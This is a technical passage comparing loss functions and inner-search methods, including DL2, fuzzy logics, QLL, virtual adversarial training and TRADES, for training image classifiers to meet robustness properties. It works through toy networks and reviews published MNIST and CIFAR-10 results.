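The DL2 sum of max(0, z_j − z_y) pushes against every rival that has overtaken the true class. It stops as soon as the true class leads, so an input that the network gets right by a logit difference of 0.001 exerts no pressure at all. Strong classification robustness leaves some room by requiring p_y to exceed η, and the direct translation of this requirement is max(0, η − p_y). Below the threshold, its gradient is

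true class: −p_y(1 − p_y)  
every other class j: p_y · p_j

Below the threshold η, the gradient of the loss max(0, η − p_y) is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y. Above η it is zero, as intended, but it also shrinks when p_y is close to zero, where the network is confidently wrong. At p_y = 0.01, the gradient on the true logit has a magnitude of about 0.01. The loss max(0, ln η − ln p_y) fixes this because its gradient below the threshold is exactly the cross-entropy gradient, which has a magnitude of 0.99 at the same input. Fischer and colleagues put their constraint on the log-probability for numerical stability, and the stronger gradient is a second benefit.

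The next table compares the losses for networks A and B. A's worst input is x = −0.1, where its margin is 2, and B's is x = 0.1, where its margin is −0.2. "Push" means the size of the gradient on the true class's logit, and η is 0.52.

| Loss | A: value | A: push | B: value | B: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.127 | 0.12 | 0.798 | 0.55 |
| Margin loss | −2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| DL2 class comparison | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
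| Threshold on probability | 0 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.25 |
| Threshold on log-probability | 0 | 0 | 0.144 | 0.55 |

If A and B were two data points in one batch, B would receive 82% of the gradient under cross-entropy and all of it under the three losses with a cut-off. The plain margin loss would give them equal shares, although A is in no danger of changing class. This is a good reason to keep the plain margin loss for the search and train the weights with a different loss.

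If B's trainable weights are its intercept (0.3) and slope (−5), a cross-entropy gradient step of size 1 at x = 0.1 raises the intercept by 0.55 and the slope by 0.055. B becomes 0.85 − 4.95x, its margin at x = 0.1 rises to 0.36, and it keeps its class throughout the ball. Almost all of the repair comes from the higher intercept, since the slope changes by only 1%. The same step turns A from 5 + 30x into 5.12 + 29.99x, which barely changes the steepness that made A fail output-distance robustness.

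The choice of threshold loss also affects where the inner search stops. Fischer and colleagues minimise the loss of the negated property, here max(0, ln p_y − ln η), which becomes flat at the first violation. Flinkow and colleagues' 2025 framework instead maximises the loss of the constraint. Because DL2 cuts that loss off at zero, the search has a gradient to follow only if one of its random restarts lands on a violation.

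Stopping at the first violation weakens the weight update only slightly. With steps of 0.01, the negated search on B stops at x = 0.05, where the true class has probability 0.512. The log-probability loss there is 0.015, about a tenth of its value at the edge of the ball, but the push on the logit is 0.49, compared with 0.55 at the edge. Once an update has repaired that input, the next search goes further out.

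### The original DL2 results

Fischer and colleagues trained networks to give the true class a log-probability above a threshold for every valid image within max-norm distance 0.3 of a training image. They added this constraint to ordinary cross-entropy with a weight of 0.2 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. To search for images that violated the constraint, they used 50 PGD steps on the first two data sets and 7 on CIFAR-10.

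Without the constraint, none of the networks met the property for any test image. With it, the reported constraint accuracy was 99.96% on MNIST, 99.91% on Fashion-MNIST and 99.95% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy stayed at 92.18% on CIFAR-10 and rose slightly to 99.60% on MNIST and 92.93% on Fashion-MNIST. One pass through the MNIST training data took 866 seconds with the constraint, compared with 14 seconds without it.

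Fischer and colleagues use "constraint accuracy" for the measure that Casadio and colleagues call "constraint security", so these figures depend on how good the attack is. The threshold is also unclear. The formula applies it to the log-probability, which cannot be positive, but the listed setting is 0.52. Casadio and colleagues take 0.52 to be a probability, which is the only sensible reading.

On that reading, the results cannot measure how often the property held. Every clean image belongs to its own ball, so a misclassified clean image already violates the property. The property can therefore hold for at most the 92.18% of CIFAR-10 images that the network classifies correctly. All three reported figures exceed this limit, so the attack missed violations that required no perturbation. The radius is another reason for doubt, because it is almost ten times the 8/255 used by Robey and colleagues.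 Even at 8/255, the most robust of the leading CIFAR-10 networks from other groups that they tested classified only 70.7% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

The DL2 experiments therefore matter mainly because they showed early on that a robustness formula can serve as a training loss. The translation is still in use, and *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* formalises it along with other logics. The stable clean accuracy may not be typical. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) tested two constraints unrelated to robustness and found that every logic it tried, including DL2, raised constraint accuracy and slightly lowered prediction accuracy. Both accuracies also varied irregularly with the weight of the constraint, so results at one weight did not reliably predict results at another.

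### Data augmentation

The simplest way to train for an unchanged class is data augmentation, which skips the inner search. The developer adds altered copies of each training image, gives them the original label and trains on everything with ordinary cross-entropy. The developer also chooses the size of the ball, the distance and the sampling method. Data augmentation does not need gradients with respect to the input, so it also works for rotations, translations and any other change that leaves the label valid.

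Casadio and colleagues added two images from the ball of radius 0.1 around each training image. In one version they drew the images uniformly at random, and in the other they used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of length ε in the direction of the gradient's signs. The second version includes a rudimentary search for bad inputs. But if the developer generates these images only once, they are bad inputs for the network at that point and may be harmless to it a few updates later. Adversarial training repeats the search at every training step.

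For B, a random point in the ball violates the property 20% of the time, so two samples include at least one violation 36% of the time. The odds are this high only because B has a single input. In an image with hundreds of pixels, random samples hardly ever come near the worst case. Even for B, the training signal is weak. Its average cross-entropy over the ball is 0.565, barely above the 0.554 at the clean input and far below the worst case of 0.798. Points to the left and right of the clean input push the slope in opposite directions and mostly cancel, so the average push is less than a tenth of the push from the worst point. In the small networks of Casadio and colleagues, augmentation did not improve robustness.

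### When a class boundary crosses the ball

All these methods assume that the label is correct throughout the ball. If a true class boundary crosses the ball, a network that satisfies the property must misclassify the inputs on the far side. A good inner search makes this worse because it finds the inputs where the label is most doubtful and trains the network to give that label there.

If two data points lie on a line, one at 0 from class 1 and one at 0.15 from class 2, and ε = 0.1, their balls share the inputs from 0.05 to 0.1. When a network gives a shared input probability p for class 1, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p under the first label and −ln(1 − p) under the second. The sum of these losses is smallest at p = 0.5, where it is about 1.39, so no network can bring the total of the two worst-case losses below that.

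A network that gives both classes 50% everywhere achieves this minimum, although it is useless. So does a network that gives both classes 50% only in the shared strip and is confident and correct outside it. If the margin has to be a straight line, any slope that classifies both data points correctly raises the total above 1.39, so training flattens the line until the network gives both classes 50% everywhere. Adding the loss at the clean inputs, as DL2 does, favours the useful network.

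Casadio and colleagues reply that single-label data sets make such conflicts rare, but they give no measured distances between classes. Their reply is also weaker than it looks, because a single label reflects how people recorded the data. Even a handwritten 7 that could pass for a 9 gets one label.

How often the problem arises must depend heavily on ε. At ε = 0.3, the ball around any image whose pixel values all lie between 0.2 and 0.8 contains the plain grey image with every pixel at 0.5. If two such images have different labels, the property cannot hold for both. Such images are plausible in CIFAR-10 but not in MNIST, where the digits are nearly white on black. Fischer and colleagues' 99.60% clean accuracy on MNIST at that radius also suggests little conflict. At ε = 8/255, only images that are already almost uniformly grey have the grey image in their ball. The reply is therefore reasonable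 for small radii and for high-contrast data, but it does not justify a radius of 0.3 on colour photographs.

Before training, a developer can partly check whether the class should stay the same within distance ε of every training image by measuring the distances between images with different labels. If two of these images are closer than 2ε, the balls of radius ε around them overlap, and the model would have to give images in the overlap both labels. Finding no such pair doesn't rule out a conflict, since a ball may still contain an image outside the data set that people would label differently.

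### When the clean prediction is already wrong

Defining the property by the true label has a different effect on data points that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation. Suppose B's data point belongs to class 2 instead. B then misclassifies the clean input, giving class 1 a probability of 0.574, and the ordinary prediction loss pushes the class 1 logit down with strength 0.57.

A robustness term tied to the true label is computed at x = −0.1, the input where class 2 is least probable. Class 2 has a probability of 0.31 there, and cross-entropy pushes the logit of class 1 down with strength 0.69. Both this term and the classification term correct the mistake. A robustness term tied to the network's own prediction is instead computed at x = 0.1, where class 1 is least probable, and pushes the logit of class 1 up with strength 0.55. If the two terms have equal weight, this almost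 cancels the push from the classification term, and B stays wrong. With the weight of 0.2 that Casadio and colleagues used, the correction is about a fifth weaker than without the robustness term.

Label anchoring mixes accuracy into the robustness term, as Casadio and colleagues object. In an extreme case, DL2's negated search starts at a misclassified clean input. The property is already violated there, so the search loss is zero and the search never moves. The robustness term then just repeats the cross-entropy at the clean input and does not depend on the ball around it.

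For a classifier, this seems a smaller fault than training the network to keep a wrong prediction. A developer who wants the weight to control only robustness can drop the robustness term for misclassified points and restore it once the network classifies them correctly. For correctly classified points, the true label and the network's prediction are the same, so either can serve as the anchor.

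## Training for a bounded change in output

Output-distance robustness compares two numbers, so it needs no substitute for the arg max. DL2's translation of "≤" gives the loss directly:

max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ − δ)

The loss is how far the output at x has moved beyond the permitted δ. It doesn't use labels, so a developer can apply it to unlabelled data and to regression networks. With δ = 1 on logits, only network A of the four one-input networks has a positive loss anywhere in its ball.

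### One training step

The distance in A is largest at the two edges of the ball. At x = 0.1 the output is 8, compared with 5 at the clean input, so the distance is 3 and the loss is 2. The weight update depends on whether the gradient treats the clean output f(x₀) as a constant or as a function of the weights. The table shows a step of size 1 on A's intercept (5) and slope (30).

| Clean output | Point found | New intercept | New slope | New distance |
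|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | x = 0.1 | 4 | 29.9 | 2.99 |
| Fixed | x = −0.1 | 6 | 29.9 | 2.99 |
| Changeable | either edge | 5 | 29.9 | 2.99 |

If the clean output of 5 is held constant in the gradient, the update shifts the whole function to bring the perturbed output closer to 5. This shift doesn't narrow the gap between the two outputs, because the clean output moves by the same amount. If the gradient flows through both outputs, their effects on the intercept cancel and only the slope changes. For A, the choice makes little difference in the long run, because a search that ends equally often at either edge pushes the intercept up as often as down.

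After 200 such steps, the slope is 10, the output moves by exactly 1 at the edges, and the loss is zero. In adversarial training, a cross-entropy step of the same size at A's worst point lowered the slope by only about 0.01.

The repair is different if the outputs are probabilities. With δ = 0.05, A fails because its probability for class 1 falls by 0.113 at x = −0.1. A gradient step there changes the intercept about ten times as much as the slope, whether or not the clean output is held fixed. An intercept of 5.9 is enough to meet the bound with the slope still at 30, because changes in the logits barely affect the softmax probabilities once the network is confident. Greater confidence alone can therefore satisfy a bound on probabilities, whereas a bound on logits requires a flatter function.

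The choice of norm also affects training. Under the max norm, the gradient reaches only the logit that has moved furthest. A developer can instead write one comparison per logit and join them with "and". This expresses the same property, but DL2 then adds up the amounts by which the changes exceed δ, so the gradient reaches every logit that has moved by more than δ.

### Why the search cannot start at the clean input

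At the clean input, the output distance is zero, its lowest possible value. For A, the squared distance is 900x², whose gradient, 1800x, is zero at x = 0. The unsquared distance, 30|x|, has a kink there, where software that computes gradients automatically usually returns zero. PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, so it normally takes a full step however small the gradient is. But the sign of zero is zero, so a search that starts at the clean input never moves.

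Cross-entropy with the true label does not have this problem. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the prediction minus the target, which is nonzero unless the network is completely certain of the true label. When the target is the network's own clean output, the prediction equals the target at the clean input, so the gradient there is zero.

Casadio and colleagues describe PGD as starting at the clean input, which cannot work for this loss. Their training with the output-distance constraint did make networks more robust, so their code presumably started from a different point. The fast gradient sign method has the same problem, because its only step uses the gradient at the clean input.

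A random start avoids this stall. From x = 0.02, the unsquared distance in A rises with a slope of 30, and the search reaches the edge of the ball in two steps of 0.04.

### What the cut-off at zero hides

The search can also stall because the loss, max(0, distance − δ), is zero wherever the bound holds. In A, this happens when |x| is below 0.033. A search that starts at x = 0.02 therefore has a zero gradient, even though the distance is increasing there and some points further out violate the bound.

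A third of random starts in A's ball land in this flat region. Restarts solve the problem for a single input, since the chance that 30 independent starts all land there is about one in 200 trillion. They help much less with images. In the earlier example of a 784-pixel image, random noise typically moved a score only about a fiftieth as far as an attacker could. If δ is a tenth of the attacker's maximum, about one random start in a million lands on a violation. Almost every search would end where it began, even though the worst violation is ten times the limit.

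Searching on the unclipped distance solves this problem. The input that maximises the distance also maximises the clipped loss, and the unclipped distance gives the search a gradient to follow inside the permitted range. The weight update can still use the clipped loss, so that training does not flatten a network that already meets the bound. No choice of loss helps the search where the network's output is itself flat. For example, if a network returns 5 until x = 0.06 and then jumps to 7, a search from x = 0.02 has no gradient to follow, and only another random start can find the violation.

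The best evidence on the harm from the cut-off comes from a different property, strong classification robustness, which is also a single comparison. Flinkow and colleagues trained networks for this property in their 2026 experiments. DL2 and their own quantitative linear logic (QLL) translate the comparison in the same way, except that DL2 clips it at zero. The table gives averages over five training runs, in percent.

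| Data set and logic | Prediction accuracy | Secure against attack on own loss | Secure against attack on QLL loss | Proved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DL2 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 24.2 | 29.2 |
| MNIST, QLL | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, DL2 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 39.4 | 15.2 | 17.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, QLL | 86.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 1.0 |

An attack on the clipped loss found no violations in the DL2 networks, but an attack on the unclipped loss found many in the same networks, so the clipped loss is clearly a poor guide for an attack. Its effect on training is harder to isolate because the unclipped loss has two advantages there. It gives the search a direction, and it keeps adjusting the weights after the property holds, which builds a safety margin. Under strong classification robustness, this further adjustment only makes the network more confident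 in the true class. It would keep flattening a network trained for output distance, so the unclipped loss might not bring the same gain there.

### Virtual adversarial training and its relatives

Training on the distance between clean and perturbed outputs is older than DL2. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced a version for data sets where only some examples have labels. It measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For clean probabilities p and perturbed probabilities q, this is the sum of p · ln(p/q) over the classes, which is zero only when p and q are equal.

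*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) sets out the method in more detail. For each data point, the search looks for the displacement, within a Euclidean ball, that most changes the output probabilities. Training then minimises

cross-entropy on the labelled data + α × the average divergence over all data

The method is called "virtual" because it uses the network's own clean prediction in place of a label. Training holds that prediction at its current value, so the gradient changes the perturbed output to match the clean one. Miyato and colleagues left α at 1 in all their experiments and tuned only the radius. They mainly wanted to improve accuracy on new data. They argued that random noise smooths the network equally in all directions, whereas the output is usually much more sensitive in some directions than in others.

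Their search also has to deal with the zero gradient at the clean input, and it does so by using curvature. For a small displacement r, the divergence is approximately

½ · rᵀHr

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at the clean input. The most damaging direction is the one in which this bowl rises fastest. Power iteration finds it by starting with a random direction d, replacing d with Hd, rescaling the result to length 1, and repeating. It never has to compute H itself. At a small distance ξ from the clean input in direction d, the gradient is about ξHd, so one ordinary gradient computation is enough for each iteration.

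In the two-input classifier, the margin is 4x₁ − 2x₂, and Hd always points along (4, −2) or directly opposite. One iteration from d = (1, 0) gives (0.89, −0.45). With a Euclidean radius of 0.1, this displacement raises the margin from 1 to 1.45, which makes the network more confident in the correct class. One iteration from (0, 1) gives the opposite displacement, which lowers the margin to 0.55. The divergences are similar, at 0.018 and 0.021, so the random start determines which displacement the search finds.

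One iteration is enough here because the probabilities of two classes depend on a single number, the margin. With ten classes, H can have up to nine independent directions, and the first iteration may give a mixture of them. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) reports that Miyato and colleagues nevertheless found one iteration sufficient in practice. They put the total computation at no more than three times that of ordinary training, far less than a search with 20 or 50 PGD steps requires. This saving depends on using a small ball, since curvature at the clean input may be a poor guide to violations near the edge of a large one.

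TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a similar loss to defend against attacks. It adds a weighted KL divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs to the cross-entropy at the clean input. Its PGD search starts at a small random displacement from the clean input, which avoids the first stall. The loss has no δ, so it has no cut-off to cause the second stall.

Logit pairing instead penalises the distance between the two sets of logits, so greater confidence alone does not reduce the penalty, as it can when the distance is measured between probabilities. Such methods need careful testing. Flinkow and colleagues cite *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach and colleagues, 2019) for the warning that the strength of a standard PGD attack depends heavily on its settings.

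These methods minimise a distance without guaranteeing a particular bound, but a low enough divergence implies one. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of at most 2δ² ensures that no probability changes by more than δ. For δ = 0.05, the divergence must be at most 0.005 throughout the ball for this guarantee to apply. A's divergence reaches 0.100 and B's reaches 0.031, so the inequality doesn't guarantee this bound for either.

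### The constant network

A network with a constant output has an output-distance loss of zero at every data point. It would score 100% on constraint accuracy, security and satisfaction, so the prediction loss is needed to prevent this solution. With ten equally common classes, a network that always gives each class a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy of 2.30. Training can reduce this only by making the outputs differ between inputs from different classes.

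How strongly the two losses conflict depends on the distance between data points and on the network's flexibility. Suppose a point at 0 belongs to class 1, a point at 0.3 belongs to class 2, and ε is 0.1. If the margin is a straight line and δ, measured on logits, is 1, the slope can be at most 10, and the best cross-entropy at each point is 0.20. With δ = 0.1, it rises to 0.62, close to the 0.69 of a constant network that gives both classes 50%. A network whose margin can bend avoids the conflict because the margin can stay flat within ε of each point and change steeply between them.

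If the second point is at 0.15 instead, the balls overlap. Both clean outputs must lie within δ of the output at any input in the overlap, so they can differ from each other by at most 2δ. With δ = 0.05 on probabilities, the best balanced solution gives class 1 a probability of 0.55 at the first point and 0.45 at the second. The network can still narrowly classify both points correctly, but classification robustness is impossible for this pair.

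The cut-off gives some protection against learning a constant network, because the clipped loss has no gradient once the output changes by no more than δ. In virtual adversarial training and TRADES, the divergence term penalises any change in the output, which favours a constant network, so the relative weight of the prediction loss matters more. In virtual adversarial training, only the loss on labelled examples counteracts this effect.

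### How the chosen logic translates "≤"

DL2 measures violations on a scale from zero to infinity, while fuzzy logics give every statement a truth value between 0 and 1. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) express comparisons in fuzzy logics as implications. The bound on output distance, "d ≤ δ", becomes "d implies δ", which is fully true when d is no larger than δ. This translation requires d to lie between 0 and 1, so it suits probabilities but not raw logits.

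The next table shows this for δ = 0.05. For the fuzzy logics, the loss is one minus the truth value. "Push" is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to d.

| Logic | Loss when d exceeds δ | Push at d = 0.03 | Push at d = 0.06 | Push at d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | d − δ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | d − δ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gödel | 1 − δ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 1 − δ/d | 0 | 13.9 | 0.2 |
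| QLL | d − δ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Łukasiewicz logic gives exactly DL2's loss. Gödel logic gives every violation the same loss, so the gradient is zero for both the search and the weight update. Product logic gives the largest gradient to outputs barely over the limit and almost none to the worst ones. Below δ, the loss is flat for DL2 and all the fuzzy logics, so QLL is the only one of the five that gives the search a gradient there.

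*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) uses output-distance robustness to illustrate a more general objection to DL2. DL2 guarantees that the loss is zero exactly when the property holds, but in practice the loss is never exactly zero. Two almost identical networks can also fall on opposite sides of δ, so that one satisfies the property and the other does not.

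The objection is weaker for a single output-distance comparison than for a complicated formula. If the true maximum of the loss in a ball is 0.01, the network is robust there with the looser bound δ + 0.01, so a small loss still has a precise meaning. A small loss doesn't guarantee this bound when training averages the loss over many images, because the average can be low despite one large violation. It also doesn't guarantee the bound if the search misses the maximum.

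### The MNIST experiment

Flinkow and colleagues tested output-distance training against a baseline, the 2025 MNIST classifier that met its output bound on most random samples but almost never under attack. They used a small convolutional network with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, measured both distances with the max norm, and restricted the ball to valid images. Each search used 20 PGD steps and 30 random restarts. They used GradNorm, an existing algorithm, to balance the constraint loss against the prediction loss. The first three columns of results are theirs, in percent. The last column is the smallest percentage of images that can be both correctly classified and secure, given the first and third columns.

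| Training | Prediction accuracy | Constraint accuracy | Constraint security | Correct and secure, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.30 | 85.64 | 0.49 | 0 |
| DL2 | 96.96 | 98.08 | 92.38 | 89.34 |
| Fuzzy logic | 86.27 | 99.15 | 92.18 | 78.45 |

Training with DL2 raised security by almost 92 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Training with fuzzy logic achieved about the same security but lowered accuracy by 13 points. The fuzzy-logic network's outputs were slightly steadier under random noise, as one would expect from a network whose output is closer to constant.

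The formula contains only one comparison, so the logics' different versions of "and" and "or" cannot explain the gap. The fuzzy logics also seem to have shared one translation of "≤", since Flinkow and colleagues listed them separately only for a drone requirement that joined two limits with "and". The implication operators they used in 2026 would have given different losses. The 2025 paper does not state the translation, so the cause of the lower accuracy remains unclear. It also gives no spread over repeated runs. It reports the best of the last ten epochs (passes through the training data), judged by the product of the three measures. If they chose that epoch using the test set, the figures are slightly optimistic.

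The paper also leaves open whether δ applied to logits or probabilities, but the baseline result strongly suggests probabilities. Under random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, 85.64% of the samples stayed within the limit of 0.05. That is plausible for the probabilities of a confident classifier, but such noise would almost certainly move some logit of an ordinary network by more than 0.05.

On that reading, the bound also ensures that an image is still classified correctly if its true class has a clean probability above 0.55. Most of the secure images in the DL2 network probably meet this condition. But the result does not show that the logits became steadier, since the network could have met the bound partly by becoming more confident, as A does with an intercept of 5.9.

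The security figures depend on the attack, and the paper does not specify which loss the attack maximised. If it was the clipped loss, a search that started without a violation would have stayed where it was, and 30 restarts would have amounted to 30 random samples. The baseline figures suggest that the attack did better than that. Violations occurred in 14.36% of random samples, so 30 independent samples per image would find none for at least 0.96% of images, whereas the attack found none for only 0.49%. Even so, 92% is best read as an upper limit on the share of images with output-distance robustness, because the experiment did not include a verifier. The two 2026 papers on quantitative linear logic do not provide a verified figure either, since Flinkow and colleagues tested other properties and Capucci and colleagues reported no experiments.

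## Training for a bound relative to the input change

Output-distance robustness has one limit for the whole ball, but the Lipschitz limit grows with the distance from the clean input, so it changes as the inner search moves. Training can measure the violation in three ways:

Clipped difference: max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ − L · |x − x₀|)  
Ratio: ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ / |x − x₀|  
Jacobian norm: the steepest slope at x₀ in any direction

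The clipped difference is DL2's translation of the property. The ratio leaves out L, which training can subtract afterwards. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, and its norm is the limit of the ratio as x approaches x₀ from the worst direction. Without the cut-off at zero, the difference and the ratio are related by

difference = |x − x₀| × (ratio − L)

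They therefore agree on which inputs violate the property, but they often disagree on which violation is the worst.

The original DL2 experiments trained for a bound relative to the difference between two training images, without an inner search. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* reports that this raised constraint accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 5.62% to 99.78%. Two pictures of clothing almost always differ by far more than ε in some pixel, so this result gives little information about the network's behavior inside an ε-ball.

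### Where each search goes

Network C's output rises by 0.8 as x goes from 0 to 0.01 and then stays level. With L = 10, the measures take these values:

| x | Output change | Ratio | Unclipped difference | Clipped difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.08 | 80 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 80 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 16 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.08 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 0.8 | 8.9 | −0.1 | 0 |
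| 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | −0.2 | 0 |

The ratio is 80 throughout the steep part. The unclipped difference peaks at x = 0.01, because beyond that point the output stops changing while the permitted change keeps growing. The clipped difference is flat from x = 0.08 to the edge of the ball. A search that starts at x = 0.09 therefore gets no gradient and stays there, although inputs closer to the center have a ratio eight times the limit.

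On Network A, by contrast, the output-distance search stalls near the clean input, where the output has moved by less than δ. The Lipschitz difference is 20|x|, which is positive everywhere except at the clean input, so the Lipschitz search climbs to the edge from almost any starting point. Starting far from the clean input therefore helps find output-distance violations, and starting close to it helps find Lipschitz violations.

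When the input is an image, random starts are rarely close to it. In C's one-dimensional ball, a fifth of them land in the flat outer region. But with 784 pixels, the largest coordinate of a uniformly random perturbation averages 99.9% of ε, so nearly every start lies near the edge of the ball under the max norm. A simple remedy is to shrink each random perturbation by a random factor before the search begins.

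Removing the cut-off also helps in C. From x = 0.09, the unclipped difference increases towards the centre, and two steps of 0.04 reach the peak at 0.01. But the search moves inward because of the term −L · |x − x₀|, which favours points closer to the centre whether or not there is a violation there. For example, the earlier network returns 5 until x = 0.06 and then jumps to 7. Just past the jump the difference is 1.4, a clear violation, but a search from x = 0.02 moves away from it, towards the clean input, where the difference is zero.

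The unclipped loss has another difficulty at the clean input, where the difference is zero whatever the weights are, so the maximum over the ball can never be negative. For strong classification robustness, an unclipped loss kept adjusting the weights after the property held, which built a safety margin, but here it can't. In network D, whose slope is 5, the search ends at the clean input, where the weight update is zero.

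The ratio of output change to input change does not penalize distance in the same way. In C, the search moves inward from the edge because the output change is constant, so the ratio grows as the distance shrinks. In A and D, the ratio is constant, so the search has no direction, but it needs none because every input is equally bad. The search fails on the network with the jump because the ratio is zero on the near side and gives no gradient there.

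Step size affects all of these searches. With steps of 0.04, a search on C's unclipped difference that starts at 0.02 jumps back and forth between 0.02 and −0.02 and never reaches the peak. *A Framework for Property-driven Machine Learning in PyTorch* (Flinkow, 2025) recommends AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adapts the step size during the search.

### Rounding close to the clean input

The ratio is zero divided by zero at the clean input. Close to that input, the ratio is defined, but rounding may make the computed value wrong. Single-precision numbers near 5 are about 0.00000048 apart, so smaller changes in the output either disappear or round up to a full step. D's true ratio is 5 everywhere, but the computed ratio is 0 at x = 0.00000004 and 9.5 at x = 0.00000005.

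A search that maximises the ratio will tend to select points where dividing by a tiny input distance magnifies rounding errors, if it can reach them. Training can prevent this by setting a minimum distance from the clean input or by adding a small constant to the denominator, but the search can then miss violations at smaller distances. Neither measure is needed when the search maximises the output difference, because the rounding error is not divided by the input distance.

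### What reaches the weights

At a fixed violating input, the gradient of the difference with respect to the weights is the gradient of the ratio multiplied by |x − x₀|. At x = 0.1, a step of size 1 lowers A's slope from 30 to 29.9 under the difference and to 29 under the ratio. Reaching a slope of 10 takes 200 such steps with the difference and 20 with the ratio. A developer can compensate for the smaller gradient by giving the constraint loss a larger weight, but one weight cannot suit violations at very different distances from x₀.

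Suppose a network's output rises by 0.02 within 0.0001 of the clean input and then stays level. Its ratio is 200, far worse than A's 30. But its largest difference is 0.019, compared with 2 for A, so training on the difference penalizes A's violation about a hundred times more.

This affects what a small loss guarantees. If the largest ratio in a ball is 10.1, the network is Lipschitz robust there with L = 10.1. If the largest difference is 0.019, the output can change by at most L · |x − x₀| + 0.019. That implies output-distance robustness with δ = Lε + 0.019, but it doesn't limit the ratio near the clean input. Training on the difference can therefore nearly reach its goal and still guarantee only a bound on output distance. This may be one reason Casadio and colleagues could not prove Lipschitz robustness for any image, even in networks trained for it.

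### How fuzzy logic turns the difference into a ratio

The choice between difference and ratio can also come from the logic that translates "≤". Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, give all their fuzzy logics the same translation. The loss for "a ≤ b" is

max(0, a − b) / (|a| + |b|)

They wanted 21 ≤ 20 to count as no less of a violation than 21,000 ≤ 20,000. DL2 gives these losses of 1 and 1,000, while the fuzzy translation gives both 0.024. If a is the output change, b is L times the input change and r is their ratio ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ / |x − x₀|, the distances cancel and the loss becomes

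max(0, r − L) / (r + L)

DL2 trains on the difference and fuzzy logic trains on the ratio, although both start from the same formula. In C, the fuzzy loss is 0.78 throughout the steep part, 0.23 at x = 0.05 and zero from 0.08 outward, the same flat outer region as DL2. The fuzzy loss also saturates, since it can never exceed 1, and its gradient with respect to the ratio is only a fifth as large at a ratio of 80 as at a ratio of 30.

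The earlier version in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* added 0.05 to the denominator to prevent division by zero. This also makes the loss behave like the difference where both changes are much smaller than 0.05. In C, the loss then rises from 0.50 at x = 0.001 to 0.74 at x = 0.01, so the search has a slope inside the steep part.

### The slope at the clean input

Computing the Jacobian norm requires no inner search, because the norm depends only on the clean input. For the two-input classifier, the Jacobian has the rows (3, 1) and (−1, 3). Under the max norm, its norm is the largest sum of absolute values in a row, which is 4, the same as the Lipschitz constant found earlier. Under the Euclidean norm, it is √10, or about 3.16, and the Jacobian stretches every input change by this factor.

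In a ReLU network, the Jacobian at an input describes the output exactly until the first bend. It gives the largest ratio for C (80) and A (30), but it gives zero for the network that jumps at x = 0.06, whose largest ratio is about 33. A gradient search can't easily look for a steeper Jacobian elsewhere in the ball, because the Jacobian is constant within each affine piece and its norm therefore has zero gradient with respect to the input.

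The gap between a point and its surroundings also limits a penalty that Hein and Andriushchenko proposed in 2017. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) describes their guarantee, in which the class cannot change within the radius

margin / largest slope of the margin anywhere in the ball

where the smallest such value over all rival classes counts. In the two-input classifier, the margin changes by at most 6 times the input change under the max norm. The guaranteed radius is 1/6, or 0.167, which is exactly where the class changes. The radius rule from Brau and colleagues gives only 0.125, because it lets both logits move by their maximum independently. Hein and Andriushchenko's penalty, however, uses the slope at the clean input, while the guarantee needs the steepest slope in the ball. For an affine network the two are the same. For the network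 with the jump, the penalty is zero and provides no protection.

### Penalties on the gradient of the loss

A network with ten outputs has ten gradients in its Jacobian, so the full norm takes more computation than the gradient of a single number. Some methods therefore penalise the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the input. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that this is almost the same as adversarial training with a single-step attack. Up to terms of order ε², such training minimises

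loss at the clean input + ε × size of the loss gradient there

When the input change is measured in the max norm, the size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its components. At the clean input of the two-input classifier, the gradient is (−1.08, 0.54), so the penalty with ε = 0.1 is 0.16. The loss rises by 0.20 at the worst corner, and the 0.04 difference comes from curvature.

Because the loss is a single number, this penalty constrains the network in only one output direction, from target to prediction. The penalty also weakens as the network becomes more confident. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* presents this weakening as an advantage, because only points near a decision boundary need a gentler slope. That argument is reasonable for classification robustness but not for Lipschitz robustness, since A violates the bound while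 its loss is close to zero.

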